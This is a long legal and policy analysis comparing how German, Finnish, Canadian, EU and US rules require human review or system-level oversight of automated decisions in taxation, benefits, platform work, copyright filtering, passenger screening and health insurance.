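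Careless review of the sample also distorts the evaluation of the software. If officials skim the random returns, they change few of them, and the filter appears to miss very little. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz warned that the national working groups were relying on this data. In almost 40 percent of the cases examined, staff had also entered the taxpayer's figures incorrectly, often under the wrong code, and officials had not marked their own changes. As a result, nobody could reliably compare what the taxpayer had declared with what the official had concluded.

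The state tax authority mainly analyzed the average extra tax that officials had collected from random returns. The auditors objected that averages don't show why an assessment changed. An average gain of €50 per return might come from many exaggerated commutes or from a few people hiding rental income, which would require different filter rules. The auditors wanted staff to study enough individual cases in detail.

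They also wanted a precise definition of a comprehensive review. Under their proposal, officials would consider every amount, however small, ask for the necessary receipts, document their reasoning and not accept a claim just because it was plausible. Team leaders would countersign the randomly selected cases. The tax authority replied that officials had handled most of the cases before it trained them, and that they were now changing more of the randomly selected returns. It agreed to review its instructions but rejected the countersignature because it did not fit a nationwide scheme for signing powers then being prepared.

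The audit covers one state several years ago, although auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems. It is still the most useful evidence about any of these laws. Germany required random sampling by law, and the sample was large enough for almost any statistical purpose. The sampling failed because reviewers examined the sampled cases no better than usual. Reviewers skim because of habit, workload and trust in the filter, and these reasons still apply when the cases are random.

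### Finland's decision to automate

Under Finland's constitution, officials answer for the lawfulness of their official acts. This principle is hard to apply when software decides a case and no official has acted. Finland therefore regulated the earlier official acts of writing the rules and deciding to put the software into use.

Parliament approved the legislation on February 23, 2023, and it took effect on May 1, with an 18-month transition for systems already running, according to *Automated decision-making* by Varma, a pension insurer that has to follow the new rules. The provisions are in the Administrative Procedure Act and the Act on Information Management in Public Administration. In a presentation on the bill, Hirvonen (2023) says it applies only to fully automated decisions based on rules and sets duties for a system's development, introduction and monitoring.

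An agency may automate a decision only if nothing in the case needs individual consideration. For example, software might renew a registration once the form is complete and the fee has arrived, but an official would have to decide whether an illness excused a missed deadline. At Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, an official takes over if a matter needs further investigation or a case-by-case assessment. Traficom does not use learning AI for automated decisions, so officials can read the rules and predict what the software will do with a given set of facts. This avoids some of the problems of machine learning, but someone can still turn a statute into the wrong rule, which the software will then apply to everybody.

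Before an agency automates decisions, it must make a documented decision to deploy the software. The Legal Register Centre, which collects fines and keeps justice registers, makes a separate deployment decision for each type of matter, stating the grounds for automation and the laws that apply. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) publishes its deployment decisions with information about each procedure and its conditions. These documents make it much easier to establish responsibility. If an automated refusal turns out to be unlawful, the person affected can identify the officials who approved the procedure, and those officials cannot shift responsibility to the software.

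Individuals can also still reach a human. The Legal Register Centre refers matters to a person if they do not meet the conditions for automation, tells people when software has resolved their case, and lets them apply for an administrative review of a negative decision. Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has also automated part of the review stage. Its software can grant some requests for review in full, but a customs official must make any decision that refuses a request or differs from what the customer asked for.

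This asymmetry is sensible, since a person who gets what she asked for rarely needs a hearing. But it also means that no one may notice mistakes in the customer's favor, either at the decision or at the review. The German audit suggests that these mistakes can be the more expensive ones, so an agency that automates its approvals needs monitoring that does not depend on people requesting review.

The law leaves a larger gap where software only prepares a draft and an officer handles the matter. When PRH works this way, the procedure does not count as automated decision-making under the Administrative Procedure Act. That is reasonable if the officer reads the file, but if she approves drafts at a glance, the applicant gets neither the safeguards for automated decisions nor a real human decision. An agency could also avoid the duty to make a deployment decision by adding a nominal reviewer,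 although the SCHUFA judgment would make this risky where Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki studied the statements that organizations and others submitted while the government was drafting the legislation. The university's *Empowering Citizens* reports their argument that the effort to digitalize administration overlooked ordinary citizens, and describes individuals as becoming "quality controllers". That criticism has some force, because an agency that monitors its rules badly will learn about a mistake mainly from the people it has harmed. Their research concerns how Finland made the law and does not measure how often the software is wrong.

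### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions that have a higher potential impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. Under the 2023 version, systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points where people intervene, and a human must make the final decision.

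The directive requires oversight of the system at every level. Before launch, a department must have processes to test its data and model for unintended biases. After launch, it must monitor outcomes on a schedule and publish information on how effective the system is. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, a senior civil servant, is responsible for this unless the head of the department names someone else. At Levels II to IV, outside experts must also review the system before launch, and the department must publish the review or a summary. Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

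In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed more specific duties. At the two lower levels, people would take part in the system's quality assurance and be able to override its decisions. At the two higher levels, they would review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct the system. Such a record of overrides might have exposed the glitch in Allegheny County. The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

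A questionnaire determines the level. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If a department scores at least 80 percent on those measures, the tool deducts 15 percent from its risk score. The level depends on the resulting score as a percentage of 169, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 percent.

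Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53 percent. That puts it in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also scores 62 points for its safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system drops to Level II, where software can decide alone. The same would happen to any system with a risk score between about 85 and 99. A department can therefore use good safeguards instead of having a person make each decision. This may be sensible if the safeguards work, but the department earns the points by answering questions about them, and the formula does not include a measured error rate.

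The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since a department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. It has the opposite effect for questions about risks, because a department that doesn't know whether its system works badly for some group scores lower than one that has found that it does and reports it.

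Many systems will fall below the level at which the directive requires human involvement. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used on employment insurance workloads list a score of 30, which put the system at Level I, so it needed neither peer review nor direct human involvement. That may be right if the system mainly sorts files for staff. A fraud-detection system in the same field, such as Michigan's MIDAS, needs much closer supervision than a program that decides which file an officer opens next.

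Canada's rules cover more systems than Finland's. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the impact assessment and monitoring by having someone approve each result. This seems clearly better than Finland's narrower scope.

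People who receive an adverse decision get an explanation and information about existing ways to challenge it. Because the directive is an internal government policy, a department that ignores it faces consequences mainly from the Treasury Board. Departments may also be unsure what to do. According to openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians that departments had looked for a standard to meet and that nobody had developed one.

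### Two kinds of review for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires both oversight of the whole system and review of individual decisions, in separate articles. It covers companies such as Uber that organize work through an app. Member states have until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law, and what a driver can enforce will depend on how her country does so.

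Article 10 requires a platform to evaluate, at least every two years, how the decisions its software makes or supports affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. The platform must involve the workers' representatives. It must also employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to do this work, including the authority to override automated decisions, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. If they find a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

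The two-year evaluation can reveal patterns that no driver could see. Suppose an app gives the best-paid trips to people who are often online late at night. A mother who works during school hours sees only that she earns less. An evaluator who compares thousands of drivers can see that the rule disadvantages most women with young children. In *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, an outline of a doctoral thesis, Baldini (2025) treats the directive, the GDPR and the AI Act together as laws that use human oversight against algorithmic discrimination. Of the directive's two articles, Article 10 is much better suited to that purpose. However, a platform may change its software every week, so two years is a long time to wait for the next evaluation.

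Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of a decision about her and discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do so. She can then ask the platform to review the decision, and it must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the software. One worker's successful complaint can therefore oblige the platform to repair the system, whereas Article 20 of the DSA does not expressly link complaints to repairs.

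Article 10 also requires a human to make any individual decision that restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account, or that harms the worker as much. Griffin and Stallman wanted something similar for social media users who lose an account, but they would have required a human only on appeal, whereas the directive requires one from the start. The directive does not say what the human must do before deciding. The Amsterdam judgment against Uber suggests that courts will ask for proof that the human did more than confirm what the software proposed.

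The directive is too new for anyone to know whether its requirements work. But its protection for the people who carry out the oversight looks valuable, because an evaluator who finds that a delivery company's dispatch software discriminates may cost her employer a lot of money.

### The AI Act's overseers

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organization that uses it. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and public benefits.

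Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Article 14 specifically names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

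Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the organization using the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* says these requirements go beyond the GDPR's general demand that human involvement be meaningful. The organization must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is short for overseeing a whole system, because an auditor who discovers after a year that a hiring tool misread foreign diplomas may no longer be able to find the applicants it affected.

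This division of labor makes sense because neither organization can do the whole job. A bank can't add a stop function to software it has only licensed, and the developer doesn't know whether the bank's loan officers have time to use it. But dividing the work also makes it easy for each to blame the other. If overseers miss errors, the developer can say that the bank chose the wrong people, and the bank can say that the screen was confusing. The overseer could end up as the liability sponge, even though the two articles put the duties on the organizations.

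The two articles do not generally specify how many decisions the overseers must look at. An employer might comply by having someone check every rejected applicant, or by having a small team watch the hiring tool's results and intervene when something looks wrong. The EDPS (2026) is similarly flexible in its checklist on human oversight. It calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere, but wants organizations to define and document their oversight in every case.

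Article 14 sets a strict rule for software that identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. The organization using it may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each verifier wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches and they work independently, both will confirm only 9 percent. If the second just agrees with the first, the figure stays at 30 percent, which is why separate verification matters. The second check also increases the number of genuine matches rejected. If each verifier, working independently, wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine matches, the pair will reject almost 10 percent.

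The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A slide on the Council of Europe's website quotes this exception with three question marks and three exclamation marks after it. The reaction is understandable, because the exception covers the uses where a second verifier would be most valuable. A false match can deprive someone of their liberty, and the London police were far too ready to trust such matches.

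Article 86 gives people affected by certain significant decisions a right to an explanation of the high-risk system's role. The AI Act does not give them a general right to have a person decide their case again, so for that they depend on laws such as the GDPR. The high-risk duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and lending, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then there will be little evidence of how organizations carry out the two articles. The experiment in which a warning did not protect recruiters and bankers from biased advice gives some reason for concern.

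### What the five regimes have in common

| Rules | What people must do | How often | Who answers | What the individual keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Fiscal Code, section 88(5) | Examine random, flagged and hand-picked returns; review the filter | Continuously, with regular reviews of the filter | State tax authorities, with the federal finance ministry | An explanation field that brings in an official; an objection |
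| Finland's 2023 legislation | Set the rules in advance; decide to deploy; monitor | Before launch and during use | The agency and the officials responsible | Notice; review of negative decisions |
| Canada's directive | Assess, test and monitor; make the final decision at Levels III and IV | Before launch, then on a schedule | A senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister | An explanation; existing appeals |
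| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Evaluate the effects of decisions; decide personally on closing accounts | At least every two years; at each closure | The platform | An explanation; review within two weeks; correction or compensation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Build in means of oversight; assign competent overseers; verify some biometric matches twice | During use; at each such match | The developer and the user organization | An explanation of some decisions |

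All five regimes combine supervision of the system with some way for an individual to challenge a decision or at least have it explained, whether in the same law or another. People have this recourse even if the system performs well on average. The regimes differ in when a human deals with a person's case. A German taxpayer can bring in a human before the decision, most Finnish applicants get a human review when they contest a refusal, and a human should make the decision when Uber wants to close a driver's account.

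Where these rules accept oversight of the whole system, they state the duties fairly directly instead of leaving people to infer them from a phrase like "subject to human review". Section 88(5) requires random selection and regular reviews, and Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive sets an interval for the evaluation it requires.

The regimes also leave a lot to the discretion of the organizations they regulate. None sets a maximum error rate, and Germany's seems to be the only one that expressly requires a random sample. Canada requires departments to publish information on how effective their systems are, but this need not include error rates. A platform could evaluate its software every two years by asking its managers whether they were satisfied, and it would be up to the workers' representatives and the authorities to object.

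Precise duties are easier to enforce. The law required officials to review particular returns comprehensively, so the auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate could open those returns and show that the officials had not done so. It would be much harder to show that a bank had given its overseers too little support under Article 26, since the AI Act does not specify how much is enough.

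## When oversight of a process can count as human review

Germany's Fiscal Code states which tax returns officials must examine. Many other laws ask only for "human review" or "human oversight", and an organization that relies on samples and audits has to argue that these satisfy the duty. There is no settled legal test for that argument. The following four questions are a synthesis of the laws and evidence discussed so far, and a court might weigh them differently:

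1. Does the duty govern each decision, or the system that produces the decisions?
2. Which purpose does the human involvement serve?
3. Can a person whom the system treated wrongly still get her case corrected?
4. Can an outsider verify the oversight?

The wording of the law matters most, because courts cannot replace a clear duty with one they think would work better. If a law requires a person to review every complaint, auditing a sample does not comply, however good the audit is. The other questions are useful when the wording is ambiguous or when a legislature is deciding what to write.

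The purpose determines what kind of work the duty calls for, since auditing a sample can reveal bias but gives nobody a hearing.

If an audit doesn't help someone, that person needs another way to get a wrong decision changed. Software might provide one if it can use new information to reverse its decisions, but the organization should have to show that the software does this.

Both methods are hard to verify. An outsider who sees that a reviewer clicked "confirm" can't tell whether she read the file. Overseeing a process at least produces records that an outsider can check, such as a sampling protocol, a list of errors and a history of repairs. If an organization won't show these records to a regulator, the regulator has little reason to believe that it oversees the process.

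Where the law's wording allows it, process oversight should count as human review only if it serves the law's purpose, people can still get mistakes corrected, and outsiders can check the work.

### Copyright filters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads. A platform without a licence can avoid liability if, among other things, it makes its best efforts to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. In practice this requires filters, which may detect a song without identifying the upload as a parody. Article 17(9) therefore provides that decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review".

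The human review requirement in Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive appears in a paragraph about complaints, in the same sentence that requires platforms to process complaints without undue delay. Read without that context, it could mean that a person must check every blocked upload. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), case C-401/19, the Court of Justice of the EU upheld Article 17 against Poland's claim that it threatened free expression, and said that "any complaint" must be subject to human review. A filter may therefore block an upload by itself, but a person has to look at the case if the user objects.

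Under the Copyright Directive, overseeing the process is not a substitute for reviewing each decision. Griffin and Stallman's argument about the DSA relies on a recital that makes complaint *systems* subject to human review, whereas the Copyright Directive applies the phrase to "decisions" in Article 17 and to "any complaint" in the recital. The judges did not say how thorough the review must be or what qualifications the reviewer needs, because the case was about whether Article 17 was valid.

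But platforms also need process oversight. The directive says that their cooperation with rightsholders must not keep lawful uploads off the platform, and the Court of Justice of the EU read this as requiring platforms to achieve that result, which is stricter than requiring best efforts. A platform can't tell from complaints alone whether it achieves this. It would have to sample blocked uploads, including uncontested ones.

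Poland also objected that lawful content might lose all its interest while the user waited for a review. For example, restoring a parody of a candidate the week after the election doesn't undo the harm of having blocked it. The judges responded partly by limiting what filters have to do. The law can't require platforms to block content if they would need to assess independently whether it is unlawful. Filters are therefore left with the clearer cases, and complaints are there to correct the mistakes they still make.

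### Airline passengers

The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send booking data to a national passenger information unit. Software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must then review each positive match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it on, so auditing a sample would not meet the requirement.

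The purpose also calls for individual review, because a false match can make an innocent traveler a suspect. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, a commentary from a digital rights network, reports that the automated analysis wrongly identifies five of every six people it flags. At that rate, 500 of 600 flagged travelers are innocent. If reviewers check every match, clear 90 percent of the innocent travelers and keep all the genuine matches, the police receive 150 names, 50 of them innocent. A random audit of 60 matches would clear only about 50 innocent travelers and leave the other 450 under suspicion.

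In *Ligue des droits humains*, case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the EU (2022) upheld the Passenger Name Record Directive but required much more than a final human check. Each passenger information unit must set objective criteria that its staff use to check whether a match concerns someone who may actually be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. The unit must document its processing, including the individual reviews, for self-monitoring. The authorities that receive a match must, where applicable, give the result of the human review precedence over the software's. The national data protection authority may audit the criteria and databases.

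The judges thus treated human review as a process that itself needs oversight. Without common criteria, one officer might clear a traveler whom a colleague would report on the same facts, and an auditor would have no standard for deciding which was wrong. But an officer who uses the criteria as a checklist may miss an innocent explanation that isn't on it.

The judgment also connects individual errors to the design of the system, because a unit revising its preset criteria must use its experience to reduce false matches. According to a summary by IEU Monitoring, a unit may not use self-learning software that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. However, reviewing matches cannot reveal suspects the software missed, so learning about them requires studying the system in another way.

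A traveler has a weaker chance of getting an error corrected herself. She must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, this seems to introduce a duty to notify people of positive matches. Without notification, the staff review may be the only protection most innocent travelers get.

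### Terrorist content

The EU's Terrorist Content Regulation of 2021 is more favorable to process oversight. Platforms exposed to terrorist content must take measures against it, which may include automated tools. Article 5(3) requires effective safeguards for technical measures, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing material that is not terrorist content.

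This duty applies to the measures, so a platform does not clearly have to have a person review every removal. Staff can also measure accuracy from a sample. Suppose software removes videos that match known recruitment films. Staff could check a random sample of its removals each week, separately review removals of news organizations' videos, and suspend matching for any film that journalists often quote. That would probably satisfy Article 5(3).

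"Verification" has to add something to "oversight". A manager who watches the number of removals on a dashboard is overseeing the tool in a loose sense but hasn't verified anything. Verification requires someone to open removed videos and judge them. The word could even support a duty to verify each removal where the software can't reliably distinguish propaganda from reporting about it.

The regulation also requires platforms to examine complaints about such removals and restore material they should not have removed. Because this separate provision gives individuals a remedy, process oversight under Article 5(3) is easier to accept. However, the complaints provision does not expressly require a person to decide complaints. If software removed a reporter's video and then rejected her complaint, the audit of the removal tool would not help her unless her video was in the sample.

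### The dancing baby

American copyright law lets a rightsholder have material taken down by sending the platform a notice. The sender must believe in good faith that the law does not authorize the use. Homar (2023), in *Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright*, explains that software largely handles both sending notices and responding to them on the platforms' behalf.

In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.*, Stephanie Lenz sued Universal after it sent a takedown notice over a 29-second home video she had posted of a baby dancing to a Prince song. In September 2015, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a rightsholder must consider fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, before sending a notice (summarized in Tushnet (2015), *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp*). A sender that fails to do so may be liable for misrepresentation.

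The court then suggested, "without passing judgment", that algorithms could be a valid middle ground. A program might send takedown notices automatically if a video's picture and sound both matched the same copyrighted work and that work made up nearly the whole video. People could review the rest. They would therefore have considered fair use in advance for a class of videos, by choosing conditions under which it was very unlikely to apply. Lenz's video would have gone to a person because Universal owned no footage of her baby for the picture to match.

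The court withdrew the passage on algorithms in March 2016. WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016) lists other deletions, including the statement that consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive". Rightsholders must still consider fair use. The amended opinion does not prohibit them from using algorithms to do so, but they can no longer cite the deleted passage as support. Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby DMCA Notice and Takedown* observes that the amended opinion gives little guidance on how intensive the consideration must be.

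Overseeing the process may be enough when a system removes copies of entire films and songs, but this is unsettled. It seems inadequate for short or altered excerpts, where fair use depends on what the user did with the work. In either case, someone whose video is removed can seek a correction by sending a counter-notice.

A written rule might be easier to verify than a person's thoughts. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *9th Circuit Sides With Fair Use in Dancing Baby Takedown Case* describes a hypothetical sender who testifies that he thought about fair use and decided it probably didn't apply. His testimony would be hard to disprove. If a program had sent the notice, Lenz's lawyers could have asked for its matching conditions and tested them on a thousand home videos.

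### Doctors and medical necessity

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

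An insurer that had doctors audit one denial in fifty would violate this duty. Overseeing the process is not enough because the law requires a clinician to judge the individual patient's case. This requirement makes medical sense because a treatment that is unnecessary for most people with a diagnosis may be necessary for someone who is allergic to the usual drug.

The act also requires oversight of the process. Insurers must periodically review how their software performs, and regulators can inspect it. These provisions could help enforce the requirement for individual review, because checking credentials would not expose rubber-stamping like that of Cigna's licensed doctors. To detect it, a regulator would need records of how clinicians handled the files and a second clinical opinion on a random sample of denials.

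### Reasons to want a person anyway

Even if a system passes all these tests, someone may still feel that a person should have decided her case. *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), by the computer scientist Reuben Binns, bases a claim of this kind on individual justice, which means judging each case on its own merits without generalizing from other cases. Software trained on past decisions has to generalize from them, even though better oversight can make its generalizations more accurate.

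If a housing agency's software rejects everyone who has been evicted, someone has to be able to consider that one applicant's landlord evicted her because the city had condemned the building.

This is a strong argument for letting people add such facts and have somebody consider them, but a weaker one for free human discretion. A housing officer also generalizes, based on the tenants she remembers, and if she can take an unusual story into account, she can also be influenced by an accent. The judges in the PNR case required common criteria partly to prevent discrimination by the reviewers. Treating people as individuals can conflict with treating them alike, so lawmakers have to decide how much of each to require.

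Griffin and Stallman's objection to hurried moderators suggests that the argument from dignity supports a claim to careful attention, but gives little support to requiring that a human merely approve the result.

The right to be heard is easier to turn into a rule. The person affected needs to know the reasons against her, have a chance to answer and get a decision from someone who considered her answer. The EU's Media Freedom Act gives news organizations this kind of right against very large platforms. Before suspending its services to a news organization or restricting the organization's content, a platform must generally state its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply.

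That act does not expressly require a human to read the reply, which shows that lawmakers can provide for a hearing without requiring a human decision. If software interpreted the reply correctly and lifted the restriction, the newspaper would get most of what it wanted. But if the software rejects the reply, the editor cannot tell whether her explanation affected the result. A human reviewer might also ignore the explanation, but a court can question the reviewer about the reasons for the decision.

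### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2020), doubts that there is a general right to a human decision. He concludes that such a right is not justified in general by accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in participating and receiving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual treatment, or harm to others. He would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination through a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

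He argues in part that human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to. People choose the data and design the software, so a claim to a human decision is about *when* a person takes part. He limits the argument to decisions that organizations make in large numbers and with enough past data to predict well. These include decisions about welfare, hiring and bail, but not many of the matters that courts now decide at trial.

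Requiring people to make decisions can do harm. Huq describes Flint, Michigan's use of machine learning to find defective water pipes. The tool was highly effective, but the city gave it up in 2018 under pressure from the community. People then chose where to dig and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents who still had bad pipes would have been better off with the tool. The example is less useful for decisions about people, who may be owed a hearing.

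He also retells a case from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* that points the other way. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

Calibration would not necessarily have helped Taylor. When a well-calibrated system gives applicants a 90 percent chance of being ineligible, about one in ten of them is eligible. If the agency refuses them all, it wrongly refuses that tenth, even though the software works as it should. An eligible applicant can't use the system's calibration to show that she is one of them.

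Huq's right would still be valuable, because it would let individuals challenge a system that is inaccurate for people like them or discriminates against them. A rejected applicant usually can't show this from her own file, so she would need the audit results that systemic oversight produces. His conclusion that there is no general right to a human decision is also compatible with narrower rights, such as a right to a human decision for people whom software flags as possible terrorists.

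### When the human only appears to be there

People also need to know what kind of decision they received. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is involved in a decision from whether one appears to be. In "skeuomorphic humanity," people perceive meaningful human involvement that does not exist. The term comes from the design practice of making a new object imitate an old one. In "faux automation," a process appears automated but a human is involved, as when a remote operator steers a delivery robot that seems to drive itself.

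Under one definition, a human is in the loop only if she has some meaningful influence over particular cases, from moving a case up the queue to overriding the result. People who write the code or label the training data do not count. This definition was chosen to study the effects on the person whose case it is, so it doesn't settle what "human review" means in a statute, but it is probably close to what most people understand by the phrase.

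It is misleading to tell a user that "our team reviewed your complaint" if software rejected it and the team audited a few hundred others. She may believe that a person read her explanation and found it unconvincing, and give up. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues warn that this kind of confusion can deprive people of a meaningful opportunity to contest decisions. It also makes it harder for the public to decide whether to automate such decisions at all, since people won't debate a change they don't know has happened.

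Even if the law accepts process oversight, the organization should describe it accurately. A platform could write: "Software decided your complaint. Our staff check a random sample of these decisions, and last quarter they found 4 percent to be wrong." Some users would find this less comforting than the usual message, but it would help them decide whether to take the complaint to an outside body.

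### Oversight for all, a person for some

An organization can reduce many of these conflicts by overseeing the whole system and also having a person review individual decisions on request or when the consequences are grave. Griffin and Stallman's proposal, with its exception for people who lose an account, is a version of this design. The Platform Work Directive goes further in grave cases by requiring a human to decide whether to close a worker's account.

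A hypothetical benefits agency shows what the mixed design could achieve. Its software refuses 100,000 claims a year, 5,000 of them wrongly. Reviewers who spend two minutes on a refusal catch 40 percent of the wrong ones, and reviewers who spend 20 minutes catch 80 percent. The agency could have reviewers check every refusal briefly, or it could audit 1,825 refusals carefully, find a fault that causes 1,500 of the errors, repair it and reopen those cases.

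Under the mixed design, the agency does the audit and also reviews 6,000 refusals carefully. Of these, 2,000 would leave someone without any income, and in the other 4,000 the claimant asked for review. Suppose that 70 of the first group and 900 of the second are still wrong after the repair. Reviewers then catch 776 more errors.

| Design | Reviewer hours | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| Two-minute review of every refusal | 3,330 | 3,000 |
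| Audit and repair only | 610 | 3,500 |
| Audit and repair, with careful review of 6,000 refusals | 2,610 | 2,720 |

The mixed design leaves the fewest wrong refusals and takes fewer reviewer hours than reviewing every decision. It also has reviewers give careful attention to the people with the most to lose. The hours exclude the engineers' work, and the table omits refusals that reviewers reverse by mistake.

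The result depends heavily on the audit finding a fault that the agency can repair. If the 5,000 errors have 5,000 different causes, the audit prevents almost none of them, and the mixed design leaves about 4,200 wrong refusals even if reviewers catch 800 individually. The quick look at every case would then do much better. An agency that wants to stop reviewing each decision should therefore first show that its errors have common causes and that it has repaired some of those causes.

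Review on request, like any right to complain, misses people who don't know about it or don't use it. The agency could reduce this problem by including a one-click way to request review in the refusal letter and by sampling uncontested refusals separately. For the most serious decisions, review should happen without a request.

The agency also has a reason to define "grave" narrowly, so the law should set the threshold by what the person stands to lose. It should not use the software's confidence, because someone about to lose her only income has a claim to a careful review even if the software reports 99 percent confidence. Her reviewer should not be the person who approved the original decision, and should report any mistake to the team that oversees the system.
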